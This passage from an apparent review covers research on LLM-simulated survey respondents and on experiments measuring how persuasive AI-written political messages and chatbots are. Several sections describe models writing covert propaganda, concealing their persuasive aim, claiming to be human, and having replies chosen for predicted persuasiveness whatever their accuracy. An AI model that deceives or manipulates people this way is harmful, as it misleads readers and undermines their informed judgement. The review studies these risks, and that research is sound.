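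One plausible reason for the difference is the answer format. A model that must give a single answer may give the most likely one for every simulated Democrat, turning 80% support into 100%. Verasight's model gave probabilities instead, and spreading these too evenly across the answers makes the parties look alike. The company did not compare the two methods side by side in that study, so this is only a guess.

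*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American voters and found weaknesses in subgroup analysis and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. In Verasight's first study, which used GPT-4o-mini, errors averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points for some small groups. Subgroup analysis is nonetheless often presented as a strength of silicon sampling, because it is as easy to simulate 1,000 members of a small group as 1,000 members of a large one.

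### Individuals

Predicting what a particular person thinks is a harder test for a model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a Taiwanese survey of 1,206 people conducted after the 2024 elections. They gave three open models five demographic facts about each person and that person's answers to 28 questions. The models then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions without seeing examples of other people's answers to them.

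The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was exactly right 52.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, and the prompts told the models how common each answer was. With a lot of personal information, the best model therefore did five to six percentage points better than that baseline. A random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from examples, was right 58.3% of the time after training on about 960 of the respondents.

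Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. On average, the language models matched respondents' answers 67% of the time on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% of the time on independence from China versus unification with it. The random forest got 56% on that question. The question's 11-point scale makes an exact match difficult, but doesn't explain why the random forest did so much better. Ku and colleagues suggest that the models may have been cautious about a sensitive subject, but they treat this explanation as tentative because removing the models' safety training gave mixed results.

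Predicting individuals more accurately can make the overall results less realistic. In the example above, giving everyone their party's majority view matches 80 of the 100 people, but it makes each party look unanimous and exaggerates the gap between them. A simulation that reproduced the correct split within each party but assigned the answers at random would get the gap right, yet it would match only 68 people on average.

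This may partly explain why the random forest's answers also varied too little in Taiwan. Their average spread was 72% of the real one, compared with 67% to 85% for the language models. Too little variation therefore comes partly from predicting people from limited information, and not only from a defect of language models.

Using much more information about each person does seem to help. Park and colleagues (2024) gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. According to Ku and colleagues, the simulated people reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A score of 100% would mean that the models predicted people's answers as well as those people reproduced them when asked again. Verasight's 2025 report is more critical of this method because the interviews gave no significant advantage over ordinary personas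 on personality questions or in economic games. A two-hour interview also costs much more than a survey, so the method makes most sense when researchers want to ask the same people many further questions.

### Links between attitudes

Surveys also show which opinions go together. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. Most people's opinions are only loosely connected, and those who hold a consistent set are mainly people who follow politics closely.

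The earlier example also shows how a simulation can exaggerate constraint. Suppose a second, unrelated policy has the same levels of support, and views on the two policies are uncorrelated within each party. Among the real people, support for the two policies has a correlation of 0.36, which comes entirely from party. In the simulation, every Democrat supports both policies and every Republican opposes both, so the correlation is 1.

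Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked for this problem in 28 models, using 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured how much of the variation in answers a single underlying dimension could explain. It explained considerably more for the simulated people than for the real ones, and the models missed weaker patterns that cut across it. After they accounted for the traits in the persona prompts, constraint (how closely opinions are tied together) fell much further in the models than in humans. The links between opinions therefore depended more on demographics in the models than in humans.

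Bang and colleagues found the same thing in three American surveys. Depending on the model and survey, simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. When they compared two samples of real people in the same way, the correlations differed by no more than 8%, so chance cannot account for results like these.

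The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models. It was tested on only one of the surveys. It also answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other two models answered them separately, and this may have made its answers more consistent. Still, there is no sign here that more capable models alone solve the problem.

These results seem to conflict with Argyle and colleagues' third study, in which the associations were close to the human ones. This is probably partly because GPT-3 had a person's real answers to eleven questions when it predicted the twelfth. Those answers already contained many of the odd combinations of opinions that real people have. A model that gets only demographics, party and ideology has no such answers to draw on, and it tends not to produce these combinations.

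### Proposed corrections

One way to make simulated answers more realistic is to give the model a more detailed persona. Kang and colleagues tested their long, interview-style life stories on what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other. This is a demanding test because a model might answer as Democrats imagine a Republican would, rather than as a real Republican would. They compared simulated and human answers on hostility between the parties, willingness to undermine democracy, and what each party thinks the other thinks of it. With the life stories, the distribution of simulated answers was up to 87% closer to the human distribution than with earlier methods.

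That is the best case, and these tests did not cover the links between unrelated opinions. Bang and colleagues tried other kinds of backstory on two open models. With one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the backstories weakened the excessive links but also made each persona's answers less consistent from one run to the next. Model-written detail can also introduce bias, as it did in the elections Li and colleagues simulated.

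A simulation can reproduce the differences between groups even if its personas answer inconsistently, which makes it look better than it is. Suppose each simulated Democrat supports a policy with 80% probability and each Republican with 20%. The party gap will be about right, but if the researcher asks again, about 32% of the personas will change their answers. Real people were more consistent in one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, crossing the midpoint of the scale between two interviews ten days apart in only 8.1% of cases. With Qwen, the usual methods of adding variety produced rates of 14.9% to 18.1%, even at their best settings, so a researcher would have substantially overestimated how often people changed their opinions.

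Their solution is to make simulated people differ in lasting ways. They call the result latent-predisposition personas. Each one receives:

- a level of interest in politics
- priorities among six values, such as tradition and security
- for those less interested in politics, particular issues on which they depart from their party's usual view

The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match real survey results, overall and by party. In the example, ten of the 50 Democrats would oppose the policy and would still oppose it the following week.

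At the same level of consistency, these personas reproduced the links between opinions better than any alternative, for both open models on all three surveys. On the survey used to develop the method, Qwen's error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. Describing hobbies and routines instead did not produce the same gain, which fits the soccer experiment by Michailidis and colleagues. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the method helped when the researchers adjusted only the overall totals, but not when they also adjusted the totals for each party.

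The adjustment needs real answers to the questions being simulated, so the method can help researchers study how a population's opinions relate to one another, but not find out what the public thinks about a question nobody has asked.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested a simpler approach than simulating individuals. They asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate what percentage of a group, such as conservative white women, would choose each answer, and compared this with the usual method of having the model answer 20 times as a member of the group. Across 84 questions and 20 groups, the direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases.

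The model's direct estimates did better largely because they had about the right spread, though slightly too much on average. When the model answered as a person instead, it often gave the same answer all 20 times. That method sometimes did better when nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

Gong and colleagues could also use the question and the group alone to predict about half of the variation in how accurate a direct estimate would be. They could not do this for the individual method. If the result holds for other models, pollsters could use direct estimates for the questions and groups where those are likely to be accurate, and interview people for the rest. But the study used one small, older model, and the survey results were public before the model's training ended, so its training data may have included summaries of them.

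Direct estimates also lack some of the advantages of silicon sampling. Researchers cannot ask a simulated farmer why she supports the carbon tax, and separate percentages for two policies do not show whether the same people support both. But a direct estimate is plainly a model's forecast of public opinion, whereas researchers can easily forget that a spreadsheet of 1,000 simulated respondents is also a forecast.

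Researchers can also combine simulation with a small human survey. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) study three ways of doing this: better prompts, further training on human answers, and rectification, which uses human answers to correct the simulated estimate. For example, if simulated support for a policy is 60% among people who were also interviewed, but only 52% of them said they support it, a researcher can subtract eight points from the simulated estimate for the whole population. The accuracy of the correction depends on how many people were interviewed and how representative they are.

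### When simulation is good enough

The strongest case for simulation is still the one Argyle and colleagues made for using it to prepare research that will then involve people. A researcher can run a draft questionnaire through a model to look for confusing wording or overlapping questions. Human respondents may still reveal problems the model misses, and checking a false alarm takes a few minutes.

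Some simulated results can mislead researchers even in a pilot. Morris and Leff found that when people could choose several answers, GPT-5.2 never selected 31% of the options, including one that 40% of the human respondents chose. A researcher who used such a pilot to remove unpopular options would have removed some popular ones. Simulated answers are also a poor basis for deciding how many people to recruit, as the calculation from ChatGPT's answers showed.

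Simulated respondents can also greatly exaggerate how people react to a message. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read about an issue and then gave their views on government spending. The messages moved real participants' opinions on the relevant issue by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved the opinions of ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and those of latent-predisposition personas by 0.39 to 0.48. The simulations reproduced much of the pattern of which messages affected which opinions, so they might help a researcher choose messages to test, but not estimate how persuasive those messages will be.

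Simulation is hard to defend as a replacement for a survey when the results will inform a decision about what the public wants, particularly on a new issue or for a small group. Reporting the results as a poll is even harder to defend. Researchers at Prolific reached much the same conclusion after comparing simulations with 996 Americans, though Prolific recruits people for online studies and so has an interest similar to Verasight's. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that they tested both simple personas and personas with full interview transcripts, and recommend simulation only for exploration.

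Political parties face a similar choice about focus groups, in which a moderator leads a discussion among perhaps six to ten people. A party can simulate a focus group much more quickly than it can recruit and run one. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fake Plastic Voters* that the choice should depend first on what the party wants to learn.

Sometimes a party wants to see how people form opinions together. In a discussion of the carbon tax, for example, one farmer might call the payment to rural families a bribe, and the others might take up the word or object to it. Novelli and colleagues think simulation cannot replace people in this kind of research, even when little is at stake. Models tend to agree too readily, lose track of their personas and suppress minority views, which interferes with the interaction the party wants to observe.

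At other times, a party only wants to compare several versions of a message. Novelli and colleagues accept simulation for this, within limits that depend on the risk and on how much real voter data the simulation uses. Generic personas may be enough to narrow down slogans for internal discussion. For a major campaign decision, simulation can suggest which messages to test, but the party should test them on people before using them. This is a decision-making framework, not an experimental result, but it fits the survey evidence well.

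They also point out a political risk. Parties already leak or selectively quote focus groups to win internal arguments, and simulations are cheap enough to repeat until one produces the desired result, which they call "results shopping". Someone in the party who opposes the carbon tax could run 20 simulated groups of farmers and show the leadership only the angriest one, so it matters who commissions the simulations and who sees all the results.

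## Randomised experiments on AI-written political messages

Simulated respondents tend to overreact to persuasive messages, so testing whether AI-written text changes minds requires human readers. A persona can affect readers through the text itself or through what readers believe about the writer, and most experiments test only the effect of the text. The barley farmer's statement, for example, emphasises drought because the prompt told the model to write as a farmer. An accountant persona would probably have made a different case for the same tax.

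### Propaganda and partisan role-play

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, report an early test from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. They took six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They summarised the main claim of each original, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each of the 8,221 participants, all American adults, gave an opinion on four of the claims without reading anything, as a control, and on the other two after reading an article.

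Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. These increases of 23 and 19 percentage points are far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Most of the gap between the two kinds of article came from two of GPT-3's 18 articles, which did not make the intended claim. When the researchers removed them, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda.

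With better prompts and only the best-performing article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. This figure is less reliable because the researchers picked those articles using the same responses that produced it, and some will have done well by luck.

The effects were probably so large because the claims were obscure. Most Americans had no firm view on whether Saudi Arabia was helping to pay for the wall, and the article may have been the only thing participants had read about it. Changing someone's mind about abortion or taxes is harder. The articles were also written as news, without a first-person speaker, so the results show that a model can write effective propaganda but not that a persona makes it more persuasive.

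*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested personas more directly. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. It wrote some messages as a Democrat or a Republican, using the party's language and beliefs without naming the party, and others without a role. Professional political consultants wrote messages on the same positions. A sample of 4,955 Americans, balanced by party, then read one message on each issue and gave their opinions on a 100-point scale.

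Role-play made little difference overall. When GPT-4 played a member of the reader's own party, its messages arguing for a position were 1.2 points more persuasive than its ordinary ones (P = 0.26), and its messages arguing against a position were 1.3 points less persuasive (P = 0.24). Those P-values imply a margin of error of about two points. A large general benefit is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of about one point is still possible, and it would matter because a message's total effect is often only two to four points.

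Messages claiming that elections are rigged were 4.3 points more persuasive when the model took on a persona from the reader's own party rather than the other party, and messages opposing vaccine mandates were 3.7 points more persuasive (P < 0.001 for both). There was no such advantage for messages on the opposite side of either issue, or on either side of the deportation debate.

Readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time, so many may not have noticed that the writer was supposed to be on their side. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have poorly understood what partisans believe, or may have reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. The second explanation fits the evidence on caricature. Because no message named its author's party, the experiment tested the effect of partisan writing rather than of a stated party identity.

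Even without being given a role, GPT-4 wrote messages that were 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants' when arguing for a position (P = 0.006) and 2.4 points more persuasive when arguing against one (P = 0.03).

### Short policy messages

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The control group read something neutral, such as a history of skiing.

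Messages from the models raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true effect) of 1.9 to 5.3. They raised support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9) and support across four other policies, including a carbon tax, by 3.2 points (2.3 to 4.0).

In the first two experiments, some participants instead read messages written by ordinary people. These raised support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban. The difference in effect (model minus human) was 0.3 points in one experiment (−1.6 to 2.1) and −0.5 in the other (−1.7 to 0.7), so neither the model's messages nor the human ones were clearly more persuasive. But the human writers were amateurs, and the models are now very old.

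Another group read model-written messages that people had chosen from sets of five. Across the two experiments, these messages were 0.9 points more persuasive than unselected ones, though the interval just included zero (−0.01 to 1.9). This is a fairer test of selection than the one in the propaganda study, because the people choosing the messages did not know how readers would respond.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, including those by Bai and Goldstein. The studies had 17,422 participants and supplied 12 estimates. On average, models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be an advantage of 0.6 points, with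 an interval of −1.4 to 2.8.

The average compares models with people, so a value near zero means that they were about equally persuasive, and the models may still have persuaded readers. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average also hides a lot of disagreement. The studies covered vaccination messages, quizzes and propaganda as well as policy, and some measured how persuasive readers thought a message was instead of whether it changed their minds. Only two of the 12 estimates concerned single written messages about politics, and both came from Bai and colleagues.

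Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences between studies by considering the model, the subject and the format together. In this analysis, conversations did better than single messages. But they acknowledge that fitting five effects to 12 estimates can produce convincing patterns from noise. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about newer models.

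### Newer models and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The first compared chatbots with campaign advertisements.

That experiment took place in August 2025 with 12,988 people. On immigration, participants either chatted with one of four models or watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person. Both the models and the person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. A control group watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, the models argued against raising it from $7.25 to $15 an hour. A technical fault replaced the human video on this issue with a blank page, so the researchers used the effect of an advertisement from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two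 samples.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each treatment raised the share of participants on the side it argued for. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true effect is probably within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Treatment | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
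| Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 (1.3) | 5.9 (0.8) |

On immigration, the four models averaged 20.3 points, 6.8 more than the advertisement. On the minimum wage, they led by 7.7 points, but this depends on the borrowed figure. Using the advertisement's unadjusted effect of 9.7 points, the lead would be 3.9.

The second experiment tested newer models on 6,157 people in November 2025, without an advertisement for comparison. Each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. The standard errors were between 2.9 and 5.1 points, so these averages alone do not establish the order. The results for the minimum wage were more precise. On that issue, Claude's effect was 6.0 points larger than Grok's, with a standard error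 of 1.4 for each effect.

These figures and the three-point effects of written messages measure different outcomes, so comparing them does not show that chatbots are six times as persuasive. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy, so a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counted in full, while a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" did not count. Bai and colleagues measured average movement along a scale.

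*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier study by a team that included all three researchers, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models. The human side was also stronger in part of the earlier study, where participants watched a three-minute video, much longer than a normal advertisement. But that study also used an advertisement of the usual length, so the longer video probably doesn't fully explain the change. Testing the older model alongside the new ones would have helped to identify the cause.

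The chatbots also had much more opportunity to make their case than the advertisements. In the first experiment, they wrote a median of 614 words and could respond to what participants said. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests this matters a lot. In conversations about British policy, AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters (3.1 to 6.1). They wrote 294 words per reply on average, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers later coached the debaters and made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, its advantage fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

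The barley farmer's statement is about as long as one of the debaters' replies. If much of the advantage in conversation comes from giving more information faster, that advantage may not carry over to a short comment on a news story, whoever appears to have written it.

The experiments do not show that models consistently favour one political side. GPT-4 outperformed consultants only on right-leaning messages. In Bai and colleagues' work, stronger Democrats moved further towards the smoking and weapons bans, whether a person or a model had written the message. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, all four models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position, but the people who heard liberal arguments had initially opposed the policies, so they may have been easier to persuade.

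### The author's claimed identity

Researchers could isolate the effect of the farmer's identity by showing everyone the same statement and telling half of them that a barley farmer wrote it and the other half that an accountant did. Few experiments appear to have done this with AI-written political text. The closest ones mostly vary whether the author seems to be a person or a machine.

In one part of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, some chatbots identified themselves as human and others as AI. Claiming to be human changed their persuasive effect by 0.00 points on the opinion scale (standard error 0.033), and the difference after five weeks was 0.018 points (standard error 0.038). However, a bare claim to be human is a very minimal persona, since it gives the reader no reason to trust the speaker about subjects such as droughts or farm incomes.

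Evidence on the effect of labelling messages as AI-generated is mixed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on persuasion, while Stanford University (2025) describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments they believed came from AI.

A source's apparent politics may matter more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party. People who read one corrected their beliefs 28% less after a conversation with the model than people who read a neutral message, and they argued back more. The researchers had instructed the model to stay truthful, and they think the warning worked mainly by changing how people saw the source. This suggests that a persona from the reader's own side could avoid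 some resistance, but the experiment did not test an invented person, and removing distrust may not have the same effect as adding trust.

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), AI-written stories that emphasised lived experience earned more respect and trust than stories dominated by opinions, but did not directly shift readers' positions. Several participants were upset to learn that AI had written the stories. The barley farmer's statement relies heavily on lived experience, so it might improve readers' opinion of farmers without increasing their support for the tax.

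### Messages tailored to the wrong reader

Campaigns can also adapt a message to its reader instead of inventing an author. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) studied this on a non-political subject, using people's politics to tailor appeals for cancer research charities.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant saw six short posts that appeared to come from six different charities. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to somebody very different, which the researchers call false personalisation. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. "False" refers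 to this mismatch with the reader, and the charity is still the apparent author.

Participants rated how persuasive they found each post on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic appeals scored 4.94, its correctly tailored ones 4.93, and its falsely personalised ones 4.55 (confidence interval 4.35 to 4.75). The gap was similar in the first experiment, where its falsely personalised appeals scored 0.34 standard deviations below generic ones (0.24 to 0.46). Falsely personalised appeals written by humans did not score significantly lower than generic ones in either experiment. One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 tailored its appeals more heavily, which would make a mismatch more obvious.

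Even so, the model's mismatched appeals scored about as well as the best human-written ones, which averaged 4.53.

Ratings of persuasiveness do not necessarily reflect what a message makes people do. Caffier and colleagues also let participants divide a real bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. Among people who gave something, the model's appeals received a share of the donated money 5.3 percentage points larger than the human ones in the first experiment (0.9 to 9.7) and 10.6 points larger in the second (4.5 to 16.7). The model's falsely personalised appeals had a clear extra penalty in ratings and "likes", but not in donations. In the second experiment, falsely personalised appeals as a whole received 11.0% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%.

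Correct tailoring increased donations compared with generic appeals in the second experiment but not in the first. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that, on controversial political issues, messages a model tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Knowing a reader's age and party may not help a model much in predicting which argument would change that person's mind, and a wrong guess can put the reader off.

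### Differences from ordinary political life

Researchers pay participants to read or chat, and often exclude inattentive ones. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, removed people who failed attention checks or finished the survey in under three minutes. Someone scrolling through comments may skip the farmer's statement. If the statement moves its readers by three points but only one visitor in 20 reads it, the average effect across visitors is 0.15 points. The undisclosed experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView is unusual because its readers had not signed up for a study.

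*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the study of petition-signing, also warns that people outside a paid survey may be unwilling to talk to a persuasive AI system. The researchers suggest that getting people's attention may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right argument. They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss a message's main political effect if that effect is to get supporters to act.

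Most of the experiments measured opinions straight after the message, as did the 76,977-person study of conversational AI by Hackenburg and colleagues. These immediate answers may partly reflect arguments that participants will forget by the next day. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* followed people for five weeks and found that chatbots were still about as persuasive as humans, but that comparison does not show how much of either effect had faded.

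Some studies compare how well people and models debate, without measuring opinion change. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, organised 192 debates among 13 computer science students and nine AI debaters built from three models. Each debater had to argue from the left or the right. When members of the public compared excerpts, the AI debaters took the top nine places for persuasiveness. They did much worse under a formal scoring system that declared a winner when one side conceded or withdrew its claim. The readers may have been rewarding fluent writing.

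The experiments also usually present only one side. In ordinary politics, another farmer might reply that the tax would ruin him, or a journalist might discover that the first farmer does not exist. Warnings about ChatGPT's bias reduced persuasion, which suggests that even brief criticism of a source can matter. But experiments that show each participant one message may understate what a campaign can do with many. They cannot measure the effect of the false impression of consensus that a hundred invented farmers could create.

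## Training and prompting models to be more persuasive

Most persuasion experiments test a model much as its developer released it. A campaigner could also pick a larger model, train it further, give it information about each reader, or tell it how to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each of these adds to a model's persuasiveness in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

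The study consisted of three experiments, run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political statements. A total of 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which gave 76,977 participations. Each time, the participant rated a statement from 0 to 100 on three questions, discussed it by text with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. One statement was that Britain should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political, such as cats or office work.

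The consent form said that participants might talk to an AI model. The researchers told the models not to reveal their aim to persuade, and explained this to participants afterwards. None of the models posed as an invented person, so the results apply only indirectly to persona text.

### Model size

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing used in its initial training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The clearest evidence comes from open models that the team trained for conversation in the same way. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by 1.2 points, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, moved them by 8.7.

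Among models post-trained by their developers, size had no clear effect on persuasiveness. The estimated effect was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in size, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger.

It was also much more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues report a gap of 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points their trend predicts from 100 times as much computing. But the 3.50 includes conversations in which a reward model helped to choose the replies. Without those conversations, the gap is 3.15 points, about the same as the predicted gain. It is reasonable to infer that post-training made the difference, but the models' sizes are only estimates from outside the company.

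### Imitating success and selecting replies

The team tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the first, imitation, they trained Llama models on about 9,000 earlier conversations in which people's opinions had moved unusually far. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.23). A large change of opinion may reflect the person or a careless answer as much as what the model wrote, so many of the "successful" conversations may have contained little worth copying.

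The second method used a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

Suppose a participant objects that a carbon tax would punish people who have to drive. Here are three invented replies with invented scores:

| Candidate reply | Predicted effect |
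|---|---|
| You're right that many people have no choice about driving. | 0.8 points |
| Most economists think a carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions. | 1.9 points |
| The money goes back to households, and a typical rural family would get £210 a year more than it pays. | 3.2 points |

The participant would see the third reply, and the process would start again after their next message. The persuading model does not change. The score depends only on how people are likely to react to the £210 figure, whether or not it is correct.

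Selection added 2.32 points to the effect of the open models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. It raised the small Llama 3.1 8B from 5.9 points to 9.0. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 50 times as much compute, reached 7.6 points without selection. With selection, the small model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored about 8.5.

Commercial models gained much less from selection. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined estimate of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. If the three scores above had been 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, picking the highest would have made little difference.

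### Personalisation

A common worry is that models will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using such data. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with personal details (including age, education, ideology and party), and gave those details to the reward model.

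On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added as much as one point. Most studies would not detect an effect this small, which may be why Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages.

However, any model in a conversation can respond to what the person says, so the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of knowing things about someone in advance. That effect could be different for a single post, where the model has no other information about the reader.

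### Ways of arguing

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven specified particular strategies, mostly taken from research on how people persuade each other. The table compares each of these with the basic prompt across all the experiments. It also shows how many fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, where the basic prompt produced 4.3.

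| Strategy | Emphasis | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any of the other strategies, as the model chose | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | The rhetoric of parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Other people's agreement | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | People's experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
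| Moral reframing | The participant's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening to the participant before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Conversations with the information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

Storytelling is the strategy closest to persona text, and it made no difference on average. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, so a large general benefit is very unlikely. This result gives little reason to think that the barley farmer's statement, if it persuades people, does so because it is a story.

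But the models told stories about other people, so participants received no apparently first-hand testimony like the farmer's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a first-person voice is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people may see AI as less empathetic, which would make strategies such as storytelling less effective. An invented author who passes for human might avoid that problem. In the closest test of this so far, GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat or a Republican, and the role made little difference overall.

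### The number of factual claims

The most persuasive strategies tended to contain the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect. The team found the same pattern when they replaced the number of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

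This is not proof that facts did the persuading. The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, and a strategy changes other things about a conversation as well. There are also exceptions. In the third experiment, the social norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less. The claims in those conversations were probably often about how many people agree, which may be a poor reason to change one's mind. (A model that reports widespread agreement is also different from a page of comments by people who seem to agree.)

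In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits on reply length and speed cut the AI systems' effect by 4.2 points, which fits the idea that the amount of information matters. Coaching led the human debaters to make 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, which at the earlier rate should have gained them about half a point. The measured gain was 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is consistent with both that prediction and no gain.

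### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. They checked the method against two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.84). All of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the ratings of other models' claims are less certain.

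The information prompt made the commercial models more persuasive and less accurate. The table shows results from the third experiment. In each pair, the first figure is for all the other prompts combined and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
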